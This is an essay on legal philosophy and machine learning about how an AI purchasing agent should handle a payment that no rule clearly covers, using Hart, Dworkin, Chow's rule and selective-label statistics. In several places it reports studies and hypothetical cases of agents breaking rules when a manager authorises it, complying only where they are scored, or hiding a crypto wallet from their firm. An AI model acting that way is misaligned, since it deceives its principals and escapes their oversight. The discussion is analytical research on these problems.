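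Experiments suggest that outside pressures strongly affect whether current models follow rules. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), blanket authorisation from a manager reduced compliance to 0% in 15 of 48 combinations of model and enforcement level. Telling agents that a peer company had been fined substantially improved compliance, mainly among models sensitive to enforcement. This looks like the bad man's reasoning, but the paper notes that a fine can also show people what counts as acceptable and make the law seem more credible. Similarly, a model that obeyed the manager might have wrongly treated her as having the power to waive the rule.

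*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training is more likely to produce agents that comply only where someone scores their behaviour. It distinguishes an agent that treats a norm as a constraint, and so pursues its goals only by permitted means, from one that breaks the norm if it gains enough. Developers can't tell from training records which kind they have produced, because the records don't cover the unscored situations in which deployed agents mostly act. The paper concludes that if no such gain should justify breaking a norm, developers should remove the types of action it forbids from an agent's options.

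The retailer could follow this advice by not giving its agent a wallet. That would prevent this payment, but the retailer can only remove options it has thought of. A supplier might next offer the agent computing time directly.

### Sanction regret

Hadfield and her collaborators also distinguish the ability to avoid punishment from the willingness to follow rules. The bad man could be normatively competent under their definition, because it measures competence by payoffs. They define "normative compliance" as voluntarily following the community's classifications, even when a violation would probably go unpunished.

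They measure compliance by sanction regret, which is the number of forbidden acts an agent commits in excess of those it would commit under the community's equilibrium policy, π*. Later acts count for less. If C(s, a) equals 1 for a permitted act and 0 for a forbidden one, the expected discounted number of forbidden acts under a policy π is

V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ(1 − C(sₜ, aₜ))],

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Sanction regret is then V(π) − V(π*).

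Suppose a buyer following the equilibrium policy would commit two forbidden acts a year, perhaps by accepting lunches that everyone tolerates. Ignoring the discount, an agent that commits twelve has a sanction regret of ten, even if nobody notices any of them. The measure can therefore detect a bad man who avoids punishment. But it counts violations without weighing their seriousness, so an agent that refused both lunches and took two large bribes would have a sanction regret of zero.

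Hadfield and her collaborators say that sanction regret loosely captures Smith's impartial spectator, because it judges conduct from the perspective of a fully informed observer, who must know how C labels every act. Suppose the purchasing agent takes 100 wallet payments before the board considers one, and a buyer following the equilibrium policy would have taken none. The payments add 100 to the agent's sanction regret if C labels them forbidden, again ignoring the discount, and nothing if C labels them permitted, so nobody can calculate the figure without first deciding the question the two agents disagreed about.

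Researchers can supply the missing labels by using a language model as a judge. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) gives the model a list of norms and an agent's recent actions, tells it to return 1 for "a clear violation" and 0 for "no violation", and treats its answers as the ground truth. The judge is also told not to make assumptions about unstated norms. It has no score for unclear cases, so it would have to give the wallet payment a 0 or a 1. Unless the norms included a separate duty to report payments, an agent that hid the wallet could receive the same score as one that told the firm about it.

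## Defaults and referral when a rule gives no answer

A purchasing agent can label a payment "permitted", "forbidden" or "nobody has decided", and leave the ethics board to extend the gifts rule to payments with the third label. The supplier still wants an answer, so the agent needs a policy for those payments. It could apply a default, which treats them all alike until the board rules, or refer the question to the board before acting.

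### Whatever is not forbidden

The best-known default is the closure principle, that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Criminal law has long had a version of it, the principle of legality (*nullum crimen sine lege*, "no crime without law"), under which a court may convict someone only for conduct that was already a crime at the time. Part of the reason is that people need fair warning of what is criminal so they can avoid it.

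The US Supreme Court relied on fair warning in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a case about another doubtful vehicle. A lower court had convicted McBoyle of moving a stolen aeroplane between states, under a statute on stolen motor vehicles. The statute covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails", which arguably includes an aeroplane. Holmes, by then a justice, wrote that people ordinarily take "vehicle" to mean something that moves on land, and the Court overturned the conviction. He doubted that thieves read statutes before they steal, but he thought the law should still warn them in words that ordinary people would understand.

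Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, points out that criminal law has this default because somebody adopted it. Some countries go further, such as Argentina, where Article 19 of the constitution permits everything that the law does not expressly prohibit. But judges in civil cases often follow no such rule, and Navarro cites the legal theorist Arend Soeteman, who explains that they needn't because finding that one party acted within its rights means finding against the other. If a new kind of machine ruins a farmer's crops and no rule mentions it, a judge who calls the machine permitted has decided against the farmer.

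### Whether law has gaps

In a 1979 essay, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that closure follows from what "permitted" means, so it holds whether or not anyone adopts it. If no law gives a man a right to some service from his neighbour, he has no such right, and a judge should reject his claim. On this view, there can be no gap in the law merely because no law covers a matter.

Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin had argued against this kind of reasoning in *Normative Systems* (1971), and Bulygin applied the objection to Raz in *El silencio del derecho* ("The Silence of the Law", 2002). Raz defines a permitted act as one that no law forbids, so his closure rule means only that what is not forbidden is not forbidden. Bulygin considers this uninformative about legal gaps, just as "it isn't raining if and only if it isn't raining" is uninformative about the weather.

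Bulygin distinguishes weak permission, where no norm forbids an act, from strong permission, where some norm allows it. The difference shows when a ban is added. The retailer could ban crypto wallets without contradiction if its rulebook had never mentioned them, but the ban would conflict with a rulebook that expressly allowed them. Raz's definition covers both rulebooks, although only the second regulates wallets. Bulygin concludes that logic can't show that a legal system is complete, and that one has to look at which norms it contains.

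According to *Mind the (Legal) Gap*, Ruiz Manero and Bayón have defended a reinterpreted closure principle, under which the norms governing judges' decisions are always complete, even if the norms for everyone else are not. The paper replies that norms for judges can have gaps too. Navarro makes a related point against Raz, arguing that a judge's duty to dismiss unsupported claims would have to come from a legal source, because it doesn't follow from the meaning of "permitted".

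A purchasing agent with an empty rulebook could say that the firm had not banned wallets, but Bulygin seems right that it couldn't cite the omission as approval.

The gifts rule raises a different difficulty, because the rulebook does address benefits from suppliers. Raz applied closure only where no law addresses an act. He accepted that the law has gaps where its words are vague or its reasons conflict, and that judges have discretion to fill them. Alchourrón and Bulygin called the doubt caused by a vague word a gap of recognition. *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) explains that they contrasted it with a gap of knowledge, where someone lacks facts about the case. An agent that doesn't know who sent a payment has a gap of knowledge, and it can investigate or presume the worst. With the wallet payment, the agent knows all the facts but still can't tell whether "personal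 benefit" covers the payment.

The closure principle can't fill that gap, since nobody can apply it before deciding whether the rule forbids the payment. The retailer would need a stronger default, such as "whatever is not *plainly* forbidden is permitted". The Court in *McBoyle* did something like this when it gave the defendant the benefit of the doubt. Courts have good reasons to do this before sending someone to prison, but those reasons may not apply to an agent deciding whether to take money.

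### Permission or caution for a machine

An AI agent doesn't go to prison or pay fines itself, so requiring it to turn down money that no rule plainly forbade isn't unfair to it. The manager who set it up might face discipline, and she can reasonably ask for fair warning. That is a reason for the board to be lenient with her afterwards, but it doesn't show that the agent should have taken the payment.

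The case for a permissive default has to rest on the freedom of the people the agent works for. *The Uncertain Limits of Law* (Navarro, 2018) recounts Hans Kelsen's view that a legal system always leaves people some freedom, because it can command and prohibit only so much. A retailer that replaced its buyers with agents that refused everything unapproved would lose some of that freedom, because it could no longer try a new kind of contract until somebody had approved it.

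Requiring caution whenever no rule gives a clear answer would also be unworkable. Navarro notes that the acts no law regulates include trivial ones, such as moving a little finger, and matters that lawmakers deliberately leave to people's own choice. The agent also does trivial things that nobody has approved, such as choosing the greeting in its emails. A sensible cautious default would cover fewer acts, perhaps those that are hard to undo and where it is unclear whether some prohibition applies.

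Within that class, the case for caution is fairly strong. A permissive default does limited damage among people because few of them find a given gap before lawmakers close it, but thousands of copies of an agent could use the same gap in an afternoon. The threat of liability may not restrain the people behind the agents either. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues observe that legal immunity often protects governments and their officials from later being held to account. They want the law to require that agents in high-stakes settings be designed to refuse illegal acts, even when their principals order those acts.

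Refusing isn't always safe, though. An agent that dropped the supplier because of its offer might leave the shops without stock. Here it can renew the contract on its merits and decline the payment, but other cases will have no middle course. A default also applies equally to a wallet that the finance department can inspect and one that it can't. The legal scholar Tony Honoré, whom Navarro quotes, said that gap-filling rules would give "a complete but inflexible system". O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to be able to consult lawyers about hard cases.

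### When to ask

Asking about everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent. In papers from 1957 and 1970 on machines that recognise printed characters, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. A machine that can't tell a letter O from a zero can pass the page to a clerk. This takes the clerk's time, but a wrong reading may do more harm. Chow's rule is to decline whenever the expected loss from declining is lower than the expected loss from the best available answer.

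For the purchasing agent, suppose that taking a forbidden payment costs the firm 100, forgoing a permitted one costs 10, and asking the board costs 2. Let *p* be the probability that the payment is forbidden. The expected costs are then:

- take the payment: 100*p*
- refuse it: 10(1 − *p*)
- ask: 2

Taking the payment has a lower expected loss than asking if 100*p* is less than 2, or *p* is under 0.02. Refusing has a lower expected loss than asking if 10(1 − *p*) is less than 2, or *p* is over 0.8. The agent should ask if *p* is between 0.02 and 0.8.

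The range is lopsided because one mistake costs ten times as much as the other. An agent that couldn't ask the board would take the payment if *p* were below 1/11, or about 0.09, and otherwise refuse it. It would therefore take the payment at *p* = 0.05 and refuse it at *p* = 0.5, but an agent that can ask should do so in both cases. If asking cost more than about 9.1, the agent should never ask.

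If the agent expects a hundred identical offers and one ruling covers them all, asking costs 0.02 per offer. The agent should then take the payments without asking only if *p* is under 0.0002, and refuse them without asking only if *p* is over 0.998. Agents with many copies therefore have more reason to ask about a new kind of case than a human buyer who will see it once.

The calculation assumes that the agent counts the harm of 100 to the firm whether or not anyone finds out. An agent that thought like Holmes's bad man would count only detected violations, so if detection were unlikely enough, it would never ask.

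Chow's rule also depends on a believable value of *p*. The agent has to estimate *p* from decisions about human buyers, and it might arrive at 0.01 because it hasn't noticed that the case is new. Detecting unfamiliar cases is a separate research problem. If Hart is right that the open-textured rule doesn't settle the wallet payment, *p* can only be the probability that the board will forbid it. An agent that refers questions in this way still has to predict the authority's decisions, though only well enough to know when to ask.

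### Marking the open questions

Another way to decide what to refer is to separate the settled parts of a rule from the open ones in advance. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose doing this with formal verification, in which a program proves that a result follows from given rules. A language model would translate legal texts into a formal language, and a small checking program that the model can't influence would accept or reject the translation.

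One example is the German law on deadlines. A one-month period that runs from 31 January ends on the last day of February, because there is no 31 February, and a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day. Once someone has written these rules in the formal language, the checker can prove that no deadline falls before the event that triggers it. It searches for a counterexample and establishes that there is none.

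The guarantee is weaker for open-textured questions. Under US constitutional law, whether Congress may regulate an activity can depend on five factors, including whether the activity is "economic in nature". The language model would judge each factor and give its reasons. The checker would confirm that the analysis covered all five factors in the right order and that the conclusion followed from the judgements, but not that the judgements were right. A lawyer could see exactly which steps relied on judgement and contest them.

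The formal language builds on Catala, a programming language for writing statutes as general rules with exceptions. A Catala program returns a definite answer if exactly one exception applies. It reports a conflict if two apply, and it returns an empty result if none applies and the rule's own condition isn't met. Heydari and Leowald read a conflict as a sign of ambiguity and an empty result as a gap. Suppose the retailer had written one exception that allowed payments for the firm's work and another that forbade payments under a buyer's control. The wallet payment would trigger both, and the program would report a conflict even if the retailer had never thought of software buyers.

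But the program might also fail to detect the doubt. If its author had defined a benefit as anything of value that reaches the buyer, the checker would certify the wallet payment as a breach, much as Hart's judge with three features would ban the toy car. Heydari and Leowald call the difference between a law and its formal version the specification gap, and they accept that their design only narrows it. They also say they haven't yet tested the design against other legal AI systems.

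They expect the settled part to grow as courts decide more cases, and use the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent to explain how. Suppose a court bans a moped from the park because its speed endangers pedestrians, although people ride it for fun. The court has ranked danger above recreation. A later court must then ban a motor scooter that poses the same danger, but need not ban a child's tricycle. An ambulance raises a consideration that neither ruling weighed, its use in emergencies, so a later court may decide either way. At the retailer, the fact that the buyer is software is also a new consideration, and rulings about human buyers would not rank it, however many there were.

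### Juries on call

The agent can ask at a cost of 2 only if somebody will answer at that cost. Courts are mostly unsuitable. US federal courts, for instance, don't give advisory opinions, so a firm can't ask one whether a planned act would be lawful unless there is a real dispute. The US tax authority rules in advance on planned transactions, but other taxpayers can't rely on the answer. The retailer's ethics board would answer, but it meets monthly and the supplier might not wait that long.

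Hadfield and her collaborators (2026) propose new bodies for this purpose, called Model Specification Institutions. Each would bring together people with a stake in a particular field, for example in a citizens' assembly or an expert panel. Members would be chosen through democratically determined procedures, as jurors are, and not by AI developers. They would write and update a document that sets standards for agents, and the institution would produce examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct for training agents. It would also run an online service that agents could query before acting. These institutions resemble the administrative bodies to which Hart's legislature delegates the details of a standard, but they would also answer individual questions.

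Hadfield and her collaborators give the example of a trade association of retailers whose members agree that their agents will resist political pressure when choosing suppliers. An agent could probably work out from the document alone that it shouldn't drop a supplier for opposing a local official's re-election. It might be less sure what to do if the official accused the supplier of unfair labour practices. It could then send the question to the association's service, which would put it to a human jury or predict what such a jury would say. For questions of law, a state could run a similar institution with licensed lawyers, and they list crypto transfers among the doubtful acts that it might classify.

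A human jury could probably handle the questions from one firm. If the retailer's agent meets a hundred new questions a year, the jury gets about two a week. But an association with 500 such members would receive 50,000 a year, or roughly 137 a day, and many of the agents would need an answer within seconds, so most answers would have to be predictions.

If every firm consulted the same predictor, even a mistaken answer might help them coordinate, as a shared forecast does in Hadfield and Weingast's model. But the predictor would then be the authority in practice, even though no jury had chosen the answer.

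Hadfield and her collaborators would keep the predictions accurate by regularly putting real cases to a jury. This works best for common questions. Suppose there are 50,000 questions a year, one in 10,000 concerns software that holds a supplier's money, and a jury checks a random one in a hundred predictions. A jury would then see such a case about once in twenty years. The predictor could instead apply Chow's rule itself and refer cases where its confidence was low, but it learns from earlier verdicts, so it would be least reliable on cases unlike them. If those verdicts involved only human buyers and it put the probability that the wallet payment was forbidden at 0.01, it would answer "permitted" without referring the question to a jury.

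## Is there a right answer before anyone has ruled?

If a predictor labels the wallet payment "permitted" and no jury ever checks, it is unclear what could make the label wrong. The gifts rule might already forbid or allow the payment, or it might do neither until the ethics board decides.

### Three ways to lack a label

An act can lack a ground-truth label because the right answer exists but nobody has stated it. Suppose a human buyer accepted a weekend in Paris from a supplier last year and kept quiet about it. Nobody has recorded a breach, but anyone who knows the rule would agree that he broke it.

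An act can also lack a label because no answer exists until an authority chooses one, as Hart thought was the case for the toy car in the park. Or it can lack a label because no authority will ever rule on it, perhaps because nobody reports it or the people involved settle their dispute privately.

There may be a right answer about an act even if nobody ever rules on it. The buyer, for example, broke the rule even if he retires without being caught. But if Hart is right about the open fringe and the board never hears of the wallet payment, the payment will never have a label.

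All these cases appear as an empty cell in a table of training data, but they call for different remedies. If the answer already exists, a careful lawyer might find it. If the board has to choose the answer, the builders have to ask the board. If nobody will ever rule, the builders have to do without a label or accept one from somebody with no authority.

### Dworkin's case for right answers

In *No Right Answer*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom later sues to enforce it. Few of the legislators had thought about Sunday contracts, and they now disagree about them, as does the public. Many lawyers would say the judge has to make up an answer. Dworkin thinks there may well be a right answer already, and that the judge should look for it.

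He begins with how lawyers talk. If Tom's contract is valid, the judge has at least a provisional duty to enforce it, and if it isn't, she has a provisional duty not to. Lawyers treat "not valid" as the plain opposite of "valid". A legal system could have a third category. It might call a contract "inchoate" if one party was between sixteen and twenty, and let judges enforce it or not as they thought best. But lawyers use no such category, so anyone who thinks Tom's contract is neither valid nor invalid has to argue for that view.

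One argument that there is no right answer is that "sacrilegious" is vague. Dworkin replies that a statute's effect also depends on the principles lawyers use to interpret its words. Lawyers could, for instance, hold that a vague statute changes the law only in cases its words indisputably cover. Dworkin doesn't recommend this principle, but it would make Tom's contract valid, so a vague word doesn't have to leave the law unsettled.

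A second argument starts from legal positivism, the view that law exists only because of what people did or decided. If nobody decided anything about Sunday contracts, there may seem to be no law about them. Dworkin answers with a game in which scholars discuss Dickens's David Copperfield as if he were a real person. Under strict rules, they may assert only what Dickens said or implied, so they can't say whether David had an affair with his schoolfriend Steerforth. Under looser rules, they may assert whatever best explains what David says and does in the novel, and most of the interesting questions about him have an answer. Dworkin thinks lawyers play something like the looser game, where the truth of a claim depends on Hercules's best justification of the settled law.

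Dworkin considers the most influential argument against right answers to be that neither side can be right if reasonable lawyers still disagree once they know all the facts. He objects that this assumes a claim can't be true unless someone could prove it to any rational person. Players of the looser literary game can't prove their claims to everyone, but they give reasons and can tell strong arguments from weak ones. A sceptic who joined the game would soon have opinions about David too, and could hardly say that nobody had any reason to hold them. Guest (2016) also defends Dworkin in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*. He thinks the logic of arguments about values presupposes that people can get the answer wrong.

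Dworkin allows some exceptions. Even under the looser rules, there is no answer to whether David had type-A blood, because nothing in his life makes one blood type likelier than another. In law, two theories might fit the settled rules equally well. Dworkin says such ties will be "so rare as to be exotic" in a modern legal system, but he accepts that they are more likely in a system with few settled rules. The retailer's rulebook has few settled rules, so even if Dworkin is right about American or British law, his argument gives much less reason to think that the gifts rule already classifies the wallet payment.

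### Hart's reply

Hart's reply to Dworkin was published in 1994, after Hart's death, as a postscript to *The Concept of Law*. He still held that every legal system leaves some cases partly unregulated, and that a judge who decides one of them makes new law. In his view she has less freedom than a legislature, because she must give general reasons and can settle only the case in front of her, so she can't introduce a new code. But where the law doesn't settle the case, Hart expected her to decide as a conscientious legislator would, by her own beliefs and values, and he accepted that another judge might properly follow different ones.

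Dworkin had objected that judges and lawyers speak in court as if the law already contained the answer. Hart thought this was mostly ritual. When judges such as Holmes and Lord Reid wrote more reflectively about their work, they said the law sometimes allowed a case to go either way. Dworkin also thought it undemocratic for unelected judges to make law. Hart replied that legislatures already delegate limited powers to officials and can usually reverse the results.

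A third objection was that judges who make law this way apply it to past conduct, which is unfair. Hart replied that retrospective law is unfair because it upsets plans people based on the known law, and in an unregulated case there is no clearly established law to rely on. By the same reasoning, if the board forbade the wallet payment, the firm's manager couldn't complain that the agent had relied on the gifts rule when it took the money.

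Hart agreed that judges use principles and analogies in hard cases, but thought this only postponed the judge's choice. Different principles may support competing analogies, as loyalty and the prevention of private enrichment do at the retailer. Unless the law also ranks those principles, the judge has to decide which matters more. Dworkin would say that she isn't free to choose, because she should prefer the principle that belongs to the better moral justification of the law. That reply works only if one justification really is better.

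### Values without a common scale

There might not be a right answer if the values involved are incommensurable, meaning that neither outweighs the other and they aren't equal either. Suppose a thoughtful board member can't decide whether £10,000 worth of free computing is worth losing sight of the firm's money. If the two were exactly equal, another £100 worth of computing would make the deal worthwhile, but it probably wouldn't settle the question for her. This suggests that the two aren't equal, and that there may be no fact about which should take priority.

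But she may just be unsure. Someone who can't tell which of two distant mountains is higher still won't be able to tell after hearing that one has grown by a metre, even though one of them is higher. Dworkin relies on a similar distinction between being uncertain which of two moral views is better and believing that neither is. He admits that incommensurable values could leave a case without a right answer, but he doesn't think anyone has shown that they do.

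Reading more judgments is unlikely to settle whether there is a right answer before anyone has ruled. As Dworkin points out, each judgment argues that one side has the better case, and so does any dissent. Judges would write that way whether they were finding answers or choosing them, so the question remains open for large legal systems. For a firm with three relevant pieces of evidence, it seems safer to assume that some acts have no label until the board gives them one.

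### Scoring an agent's labels

The disagreement affects what a test of an agent measures. Suppose the retailer tests its agent on 100 acts, 80 of which the gifts rule plainly settles. The agent labels all 80 correctly and labels each of the other 20 "permitted" or "forbidden". The board later agrees with 12 of those 20 labels.

If all 20 had right answers and the board found them, the agent's score was already 92 out of 100 before the board met. If the board made mistakes, the agent's real score might be higher or lower, and perhaps nobody could prove it. The retailer could ask a panel of lawyers to check, but their labels would be more opinions about the same question.

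If Hart is right that the 20 acts had no right answer before the board ruled, the agent scored 80 out of 80, and its other 20 answers were neither correct nor incorrect when it gave them. The 12 matches show how well it predicted the board, and coin tosses would have matched about ten. An agent that answered "unsettled" for all 20 would have done better, but if Dworkin is right, it would have failed to answer 20 questions. Applying Hart's view also requires someone to decide which acts are unsettled, and people may disagree about that.

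In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart considers whether the British Parliament could require an engineers' union to approve any future law on engineers' pay. He thinks such questions may have "no answer—only answers" until a court decides, after which the court's answer has an authority that the others lack. A developer should therefore use the board's ruling as the label when training agents for later cases. If she also marks labels from before the ruling as wrong, she treats the board's choice as a fact that the agent had missed.

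### What the board would have said

Defenders of prediction propose scoring a label against what the board would say if asked. Their proposal works only if there is a fact about what the board would say, even though it seems to avoid this dispute.

Suppose the board has five members, and any three of them can hear a case. Three members would allow the wallet payment and two would forbid it. Of the ten possible panels, the three that include both strict members would forbid the payment, and the other seven would allow it. The full board would allow it by three votes to two. Each panel would give a definite answer, but there is no single answer that "the board" would give unless its procedure determines which members hear the case.

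The order of cases can change the outcome even if the same members always sit and hear the same arguments. Suppose they try to treat similar cases alike. If the first software buyer they consider reported its payment immediately and spent it on the firm's work, they may allow the payment and treat later ones leniently. If the first buyer instead renewed a bad contract in return for money, they may ban all such payments, including the one they might have allowed had it come first.

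Dworkin mentions a similar puzzle about a man, Charles, who died without ever facing danger. Some philosophers think it wrong to say either that Charles was brave or that he wasn't, because there could be no evidence either way. Asking what he would have done in danger wouldn't settle the question if his response depended on the kind of danger and how he felt that day. The prediction criterion has the same problem with the wallet payment when the board's answer depends on who sits on it or which case comes first.

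On the prediction view, there is a definite answer about the weekend in Paris, because every panel would forbid it. There could also be one about an unsettled act, for instance if all five members distrusted cryptocurrency. Where the panels would disagree, a defender of prediction can give a probability instead of calling the act permitted or forbidden. If the firm chooses panels by lot, the chance of a ruling against the payment is 0.3.

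### Scoring a probability

Forecasters often score probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Here, a ruling that forbids an act counts as 1 and a ruling that permits it counts as 0. An agent that forecasts a 0.6 chance of a prohibition scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the board forbids the act, and 0.6² = 0.36 if the board permits it. The forecast can be scored only if the board rules.

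This method gives the agent a reason to report the probability it believes. If the chance of a prohibition really is 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has the lowest possible expected loss, 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A forecast of 1 has an expected loss of 0.4, because its loss is 1 whenever the board permits the act.

But a forecaster who knew nothing and always said 0.5 would lose 0.25 every time, which is only 0.01 worse. A single ruling is therefore very little evidence of whether 0.6 was a good forecast. If every case were this close, the retailer would need about 400 rulings to clearly distinguish the better forecaster's advantage from luck, which would take 40 years if the board heard ten such cases a year.

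A good score also shows only that the agent foresees rulings, mistaken ones included.

### The acts that reach a court

Rulings are also a poor sample of what agents do. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, gave the classic explanation, the economic theory that Lera and colleagues discuss. Two parties who expect the same verdict can save the cost of a trial by settling on roughly those terms. Parties are more likely to go to court when they expect different verdicts, which happens more often in close cases. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, quote Priest and Klein's conclusion that litigated disputes are "neither a random nor a representative sample of the set of all disputes".

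Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials whatever the legal standard. Lee and Klerman (2016) proved a version of this prediction from the original model's assumptions. According to *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, most other models of litigation don't support the prediction, but nearly all of them, along with a large body of evidence, support the basic point about selection.

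Many disputes never even reach a settlement. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990) describes disputes as a pyramid with published cases at the top, and suggests that the base is especially wide for employment discrimination. The base may be even wider for AI agents, because people may not notice what the agents did.

Suppose software agents that buy for various firms accept 100 payments from suppliers, and a court would forbid 20 of them if it heard every case. Only ten cases reach a court, mostly the doubtful ones, and the court forbids five of those payments. It would have forbidden 15 of the other 90, or about 17%. A predictor trained on the ten rulings would estimate a 50% chance of prohibition, three times the rate among the payments that never reached a court.

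The scores would not show the error. On the ten rulings, a predictor that always predicted 0.5 would have an average loss of 0.25. One that always predicted 0.2, the correct rate for all 100 payments, would look worse, with an average loss of 0.34. If the court had ruled on every payment, the first predictor's average loss would still have been 0.25, but the second's would have been 0.16.

The bias could also run the other way. If agents hid their worst payments and reported the harmless ones, the rulings would make a prohibition look less likely than it is. *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (Klerman and Lee, 2014) shows that researchers may still be able to learn from litigated cases under standard models of settlement. To use such a model here, a predictor's builders would need to know something about which disputes over software buyers are settled and which go unnoticed.

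### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), a computer science paper, describes a similar difficulty, using bail as an example. Researchers learn whether a defendant returns for his court date only if a judge releases him, so they can't test a program on all defendants. The paper's method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Roughly, it starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released and lets the program detain the riskiest of them until it releases as few people as a stricter judge. The researchers then compare how many people released by the program and by the stricter judge failed to return.

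The retailer could try something similar if one manager referred many more payments to the board than her colleagues did. That wouldn't help with a kind of payment that no manager had ever referred.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as *Y* = *ZY**, where *Y** is the underlying label, *Z* is 1 if the label is observed and 0 if it isn't, and *Y* is what the researcher sees. If 1 means "forbidden", an act that nobody referred to the board gets a 0, the same as an act the board permitted. Builders who ignored *Z* would therefore count every unreported bribe as permitted.

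A judge may also see things that the records leave out. The paper can then only narrow the answer to a range, which is called partial identification. To get a single answer, it assumes that among acts with the same recorded features, the chance of being labeled doesn't depend on what the label would be, and that every kind of act has some chance of being labeled. The retailer's files don't meet the second assumption for software buyers, because the board has never considered a software buyer.

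De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here even when the records contain everything relevant. They suggest using cases where experts decide consistently. For example, if every manager allows negotiated discounts without asking the board, the people building a predictor could reasonably label those discounts "permitted". But managers have no consistent practice for software that can spend money.

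*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new statistical methods for this problem and notes that researchers have to evaluate AI systems with data from the decisions they hope to improve.

These methods try to recover a missing *Y**, which makes sense for the weekend in Paris. For the wallet payment, Dworkin could accept the notation and treat *Y** as the right answer that nobody has stated. Hart could accept it only as a description of what the board would choose, and if that choice depends on the panel or the order of cases, there may be no single *Y** to recover. The same doubt applies to the 100 payments, because a court that heard them all would set precedents along the way, and might not forbid the same 20 if it heard them in a different order.

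### The authority's own question

The people who make the ruling can't reach it by predicting themselves, just as Hart's scorer can't apply a rule by predicting his own decisions. Suppose the board's chair uses a predictor for the wallet payment, and it gives a 0.6 chance that she will forbid it. That figure gives her no evidence about whether loyalty matters more than free computing time, because it is based on an estimate of what she would think about that question, and she hasn't yet thought about it.

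She could decide to forbid any act that the predictor gives a more than 50% chance of being forbidden. The predictor would then always be right about her rulings, but only because she followed it. If it had given the payment a 40% chance, she would have allowed the payment and the prediction would still have been right. The predictor's record would no longer be evidence of how well it predicts what the gifts rule requires, or even how she would rule on her own.

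Dworkin imagines a machine that uses the blood chemistry of players of the literary game to predict what they will believe about David Copperfield. Even if it worked perfectly, the players would still have reasons for preferring one interpretation to another. Likewise, a perfect forecast of the chair's ruling couldn't replace her reasons for it. With only the forecast, she could tell the supplier that a machine had predicted her refusal, but not why it couldn't pay the agent.

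An authority can sometimes predict how others will decide. A junior panel might forecast what the full board would say on appeal, and a member might forecast her colleagues' votes before proposing a compromise. But the full board has no higher body whose decision it could predict. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart says that a court's statement of a rule must either express a standard it accepts or disguise a completely free choice.

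The board therefore needs some other way to decide, but that doesn't mean a right answer exists. The chair may look for one, as Dworkin recommends, or she may conclude that the rule allows either answer and choose the one she can best defend. The same question would arise if a program took over the board's work. The program could predict how the old members would have voted, but that would help only if someone had already decided that their votes should count.

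## Unprecedented conduct as distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers explain why unprecedented conduct is hard to classify in terms of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a program learns from, such as those in the ethics board's files, and the cases it meets later. This explains much of how an agent could misclassify the wallet payment, but only if the payment already has a correct label.

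### A new mix of cases or a new link to the label

Let *x* stand for the recorded features of a case and *y* for its label. A covariate shift changes *p*(*x*), how often each kind of case occurs, but not *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of a label given the features. A concept shift, which *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) calls a class-posterior shift, changes *p*(*y* | *x*). If suppliers offer the retailer's buyers fewer lunches and more rebates, and the board treats each as before, that is a covariate shift. If the board stops allowing free training, that is a concept shift, because the same offer now gets a different label.

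Builders can often correct for a covariate shift by reweighting past data, a method that *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces back to work by Shimodaira in 2000. Suppose 90% of the offers in the retailer's files were lunches and 10% were rebates, but next year they will be half and half. A program that misclassifies 2% of lunches and 20% of rebates has an error rate of 3.8% on the old mix and 11% on the new one. The builders give each past case a weight of

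*w*(*x*) = *p*_new(*x*) / *p*_old(*x*),

so a lunch counts 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 times, and a rebate counts 0.5/0.1, or five times. The weighted error rate on the old files is then 11%, and training that reduces it will concentrate on rebates.

Payments to software buyers had a probability of zero in the old files, so calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero, and there is no past case to apply the weight to. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), which concerns medical tests, gives the example of a dataset that contains no women, a gap that can't be fixed by giving some of the men more weight.

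The wallet payment is a new kind of case only if the files record something that distinguishes it from past cases. If they list only who controlled the money and who benefited, the payment looks identical to the rebate that a human buyer banked and spent on the firm. The board ruled against that buyer, so a program would probably call the payment forbidden. If the board then allowed it, the builders would see a concept shift, in which the same features get a new label. If the files also recorded whether the buyer was human, which nobody had a reason to do before software bought things, the builders would see a kind of case with no past examples.

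### Three rules for a toy car

A new kind of case would still be easy to classify if only one rule fitted the old ones. Usually many do. Suppose a park keeper has records of five things that people tried to bring into the park, and a program learns from three of their features:

| | Has a motor | Is noisy or dangerous | Carries an adult | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, bus, motorcycle | yes | yes | yes | forbidden |
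| Pram, child's foot scooter | no | no | no | allowed |
| Electric toy car | yes | no | no | none |

The program could ban anything that has a motor, anything noisy or dangerous, or anything that carries an adult. Each rule matches all five recorded labels, but the first bans the electric toy car and the other two allow it.

Three yes-or-no features can combine in eight ways, and the records cover only two, all yes and all no. A rule can ban or allow each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the records, and half of them ban the toy car. Thousands more records of cars and prams would not eliminate any of the 64. Even the table depends on judgement, because somebody had to decide that the toy car isn't noisy and that its colour doesn't matter.

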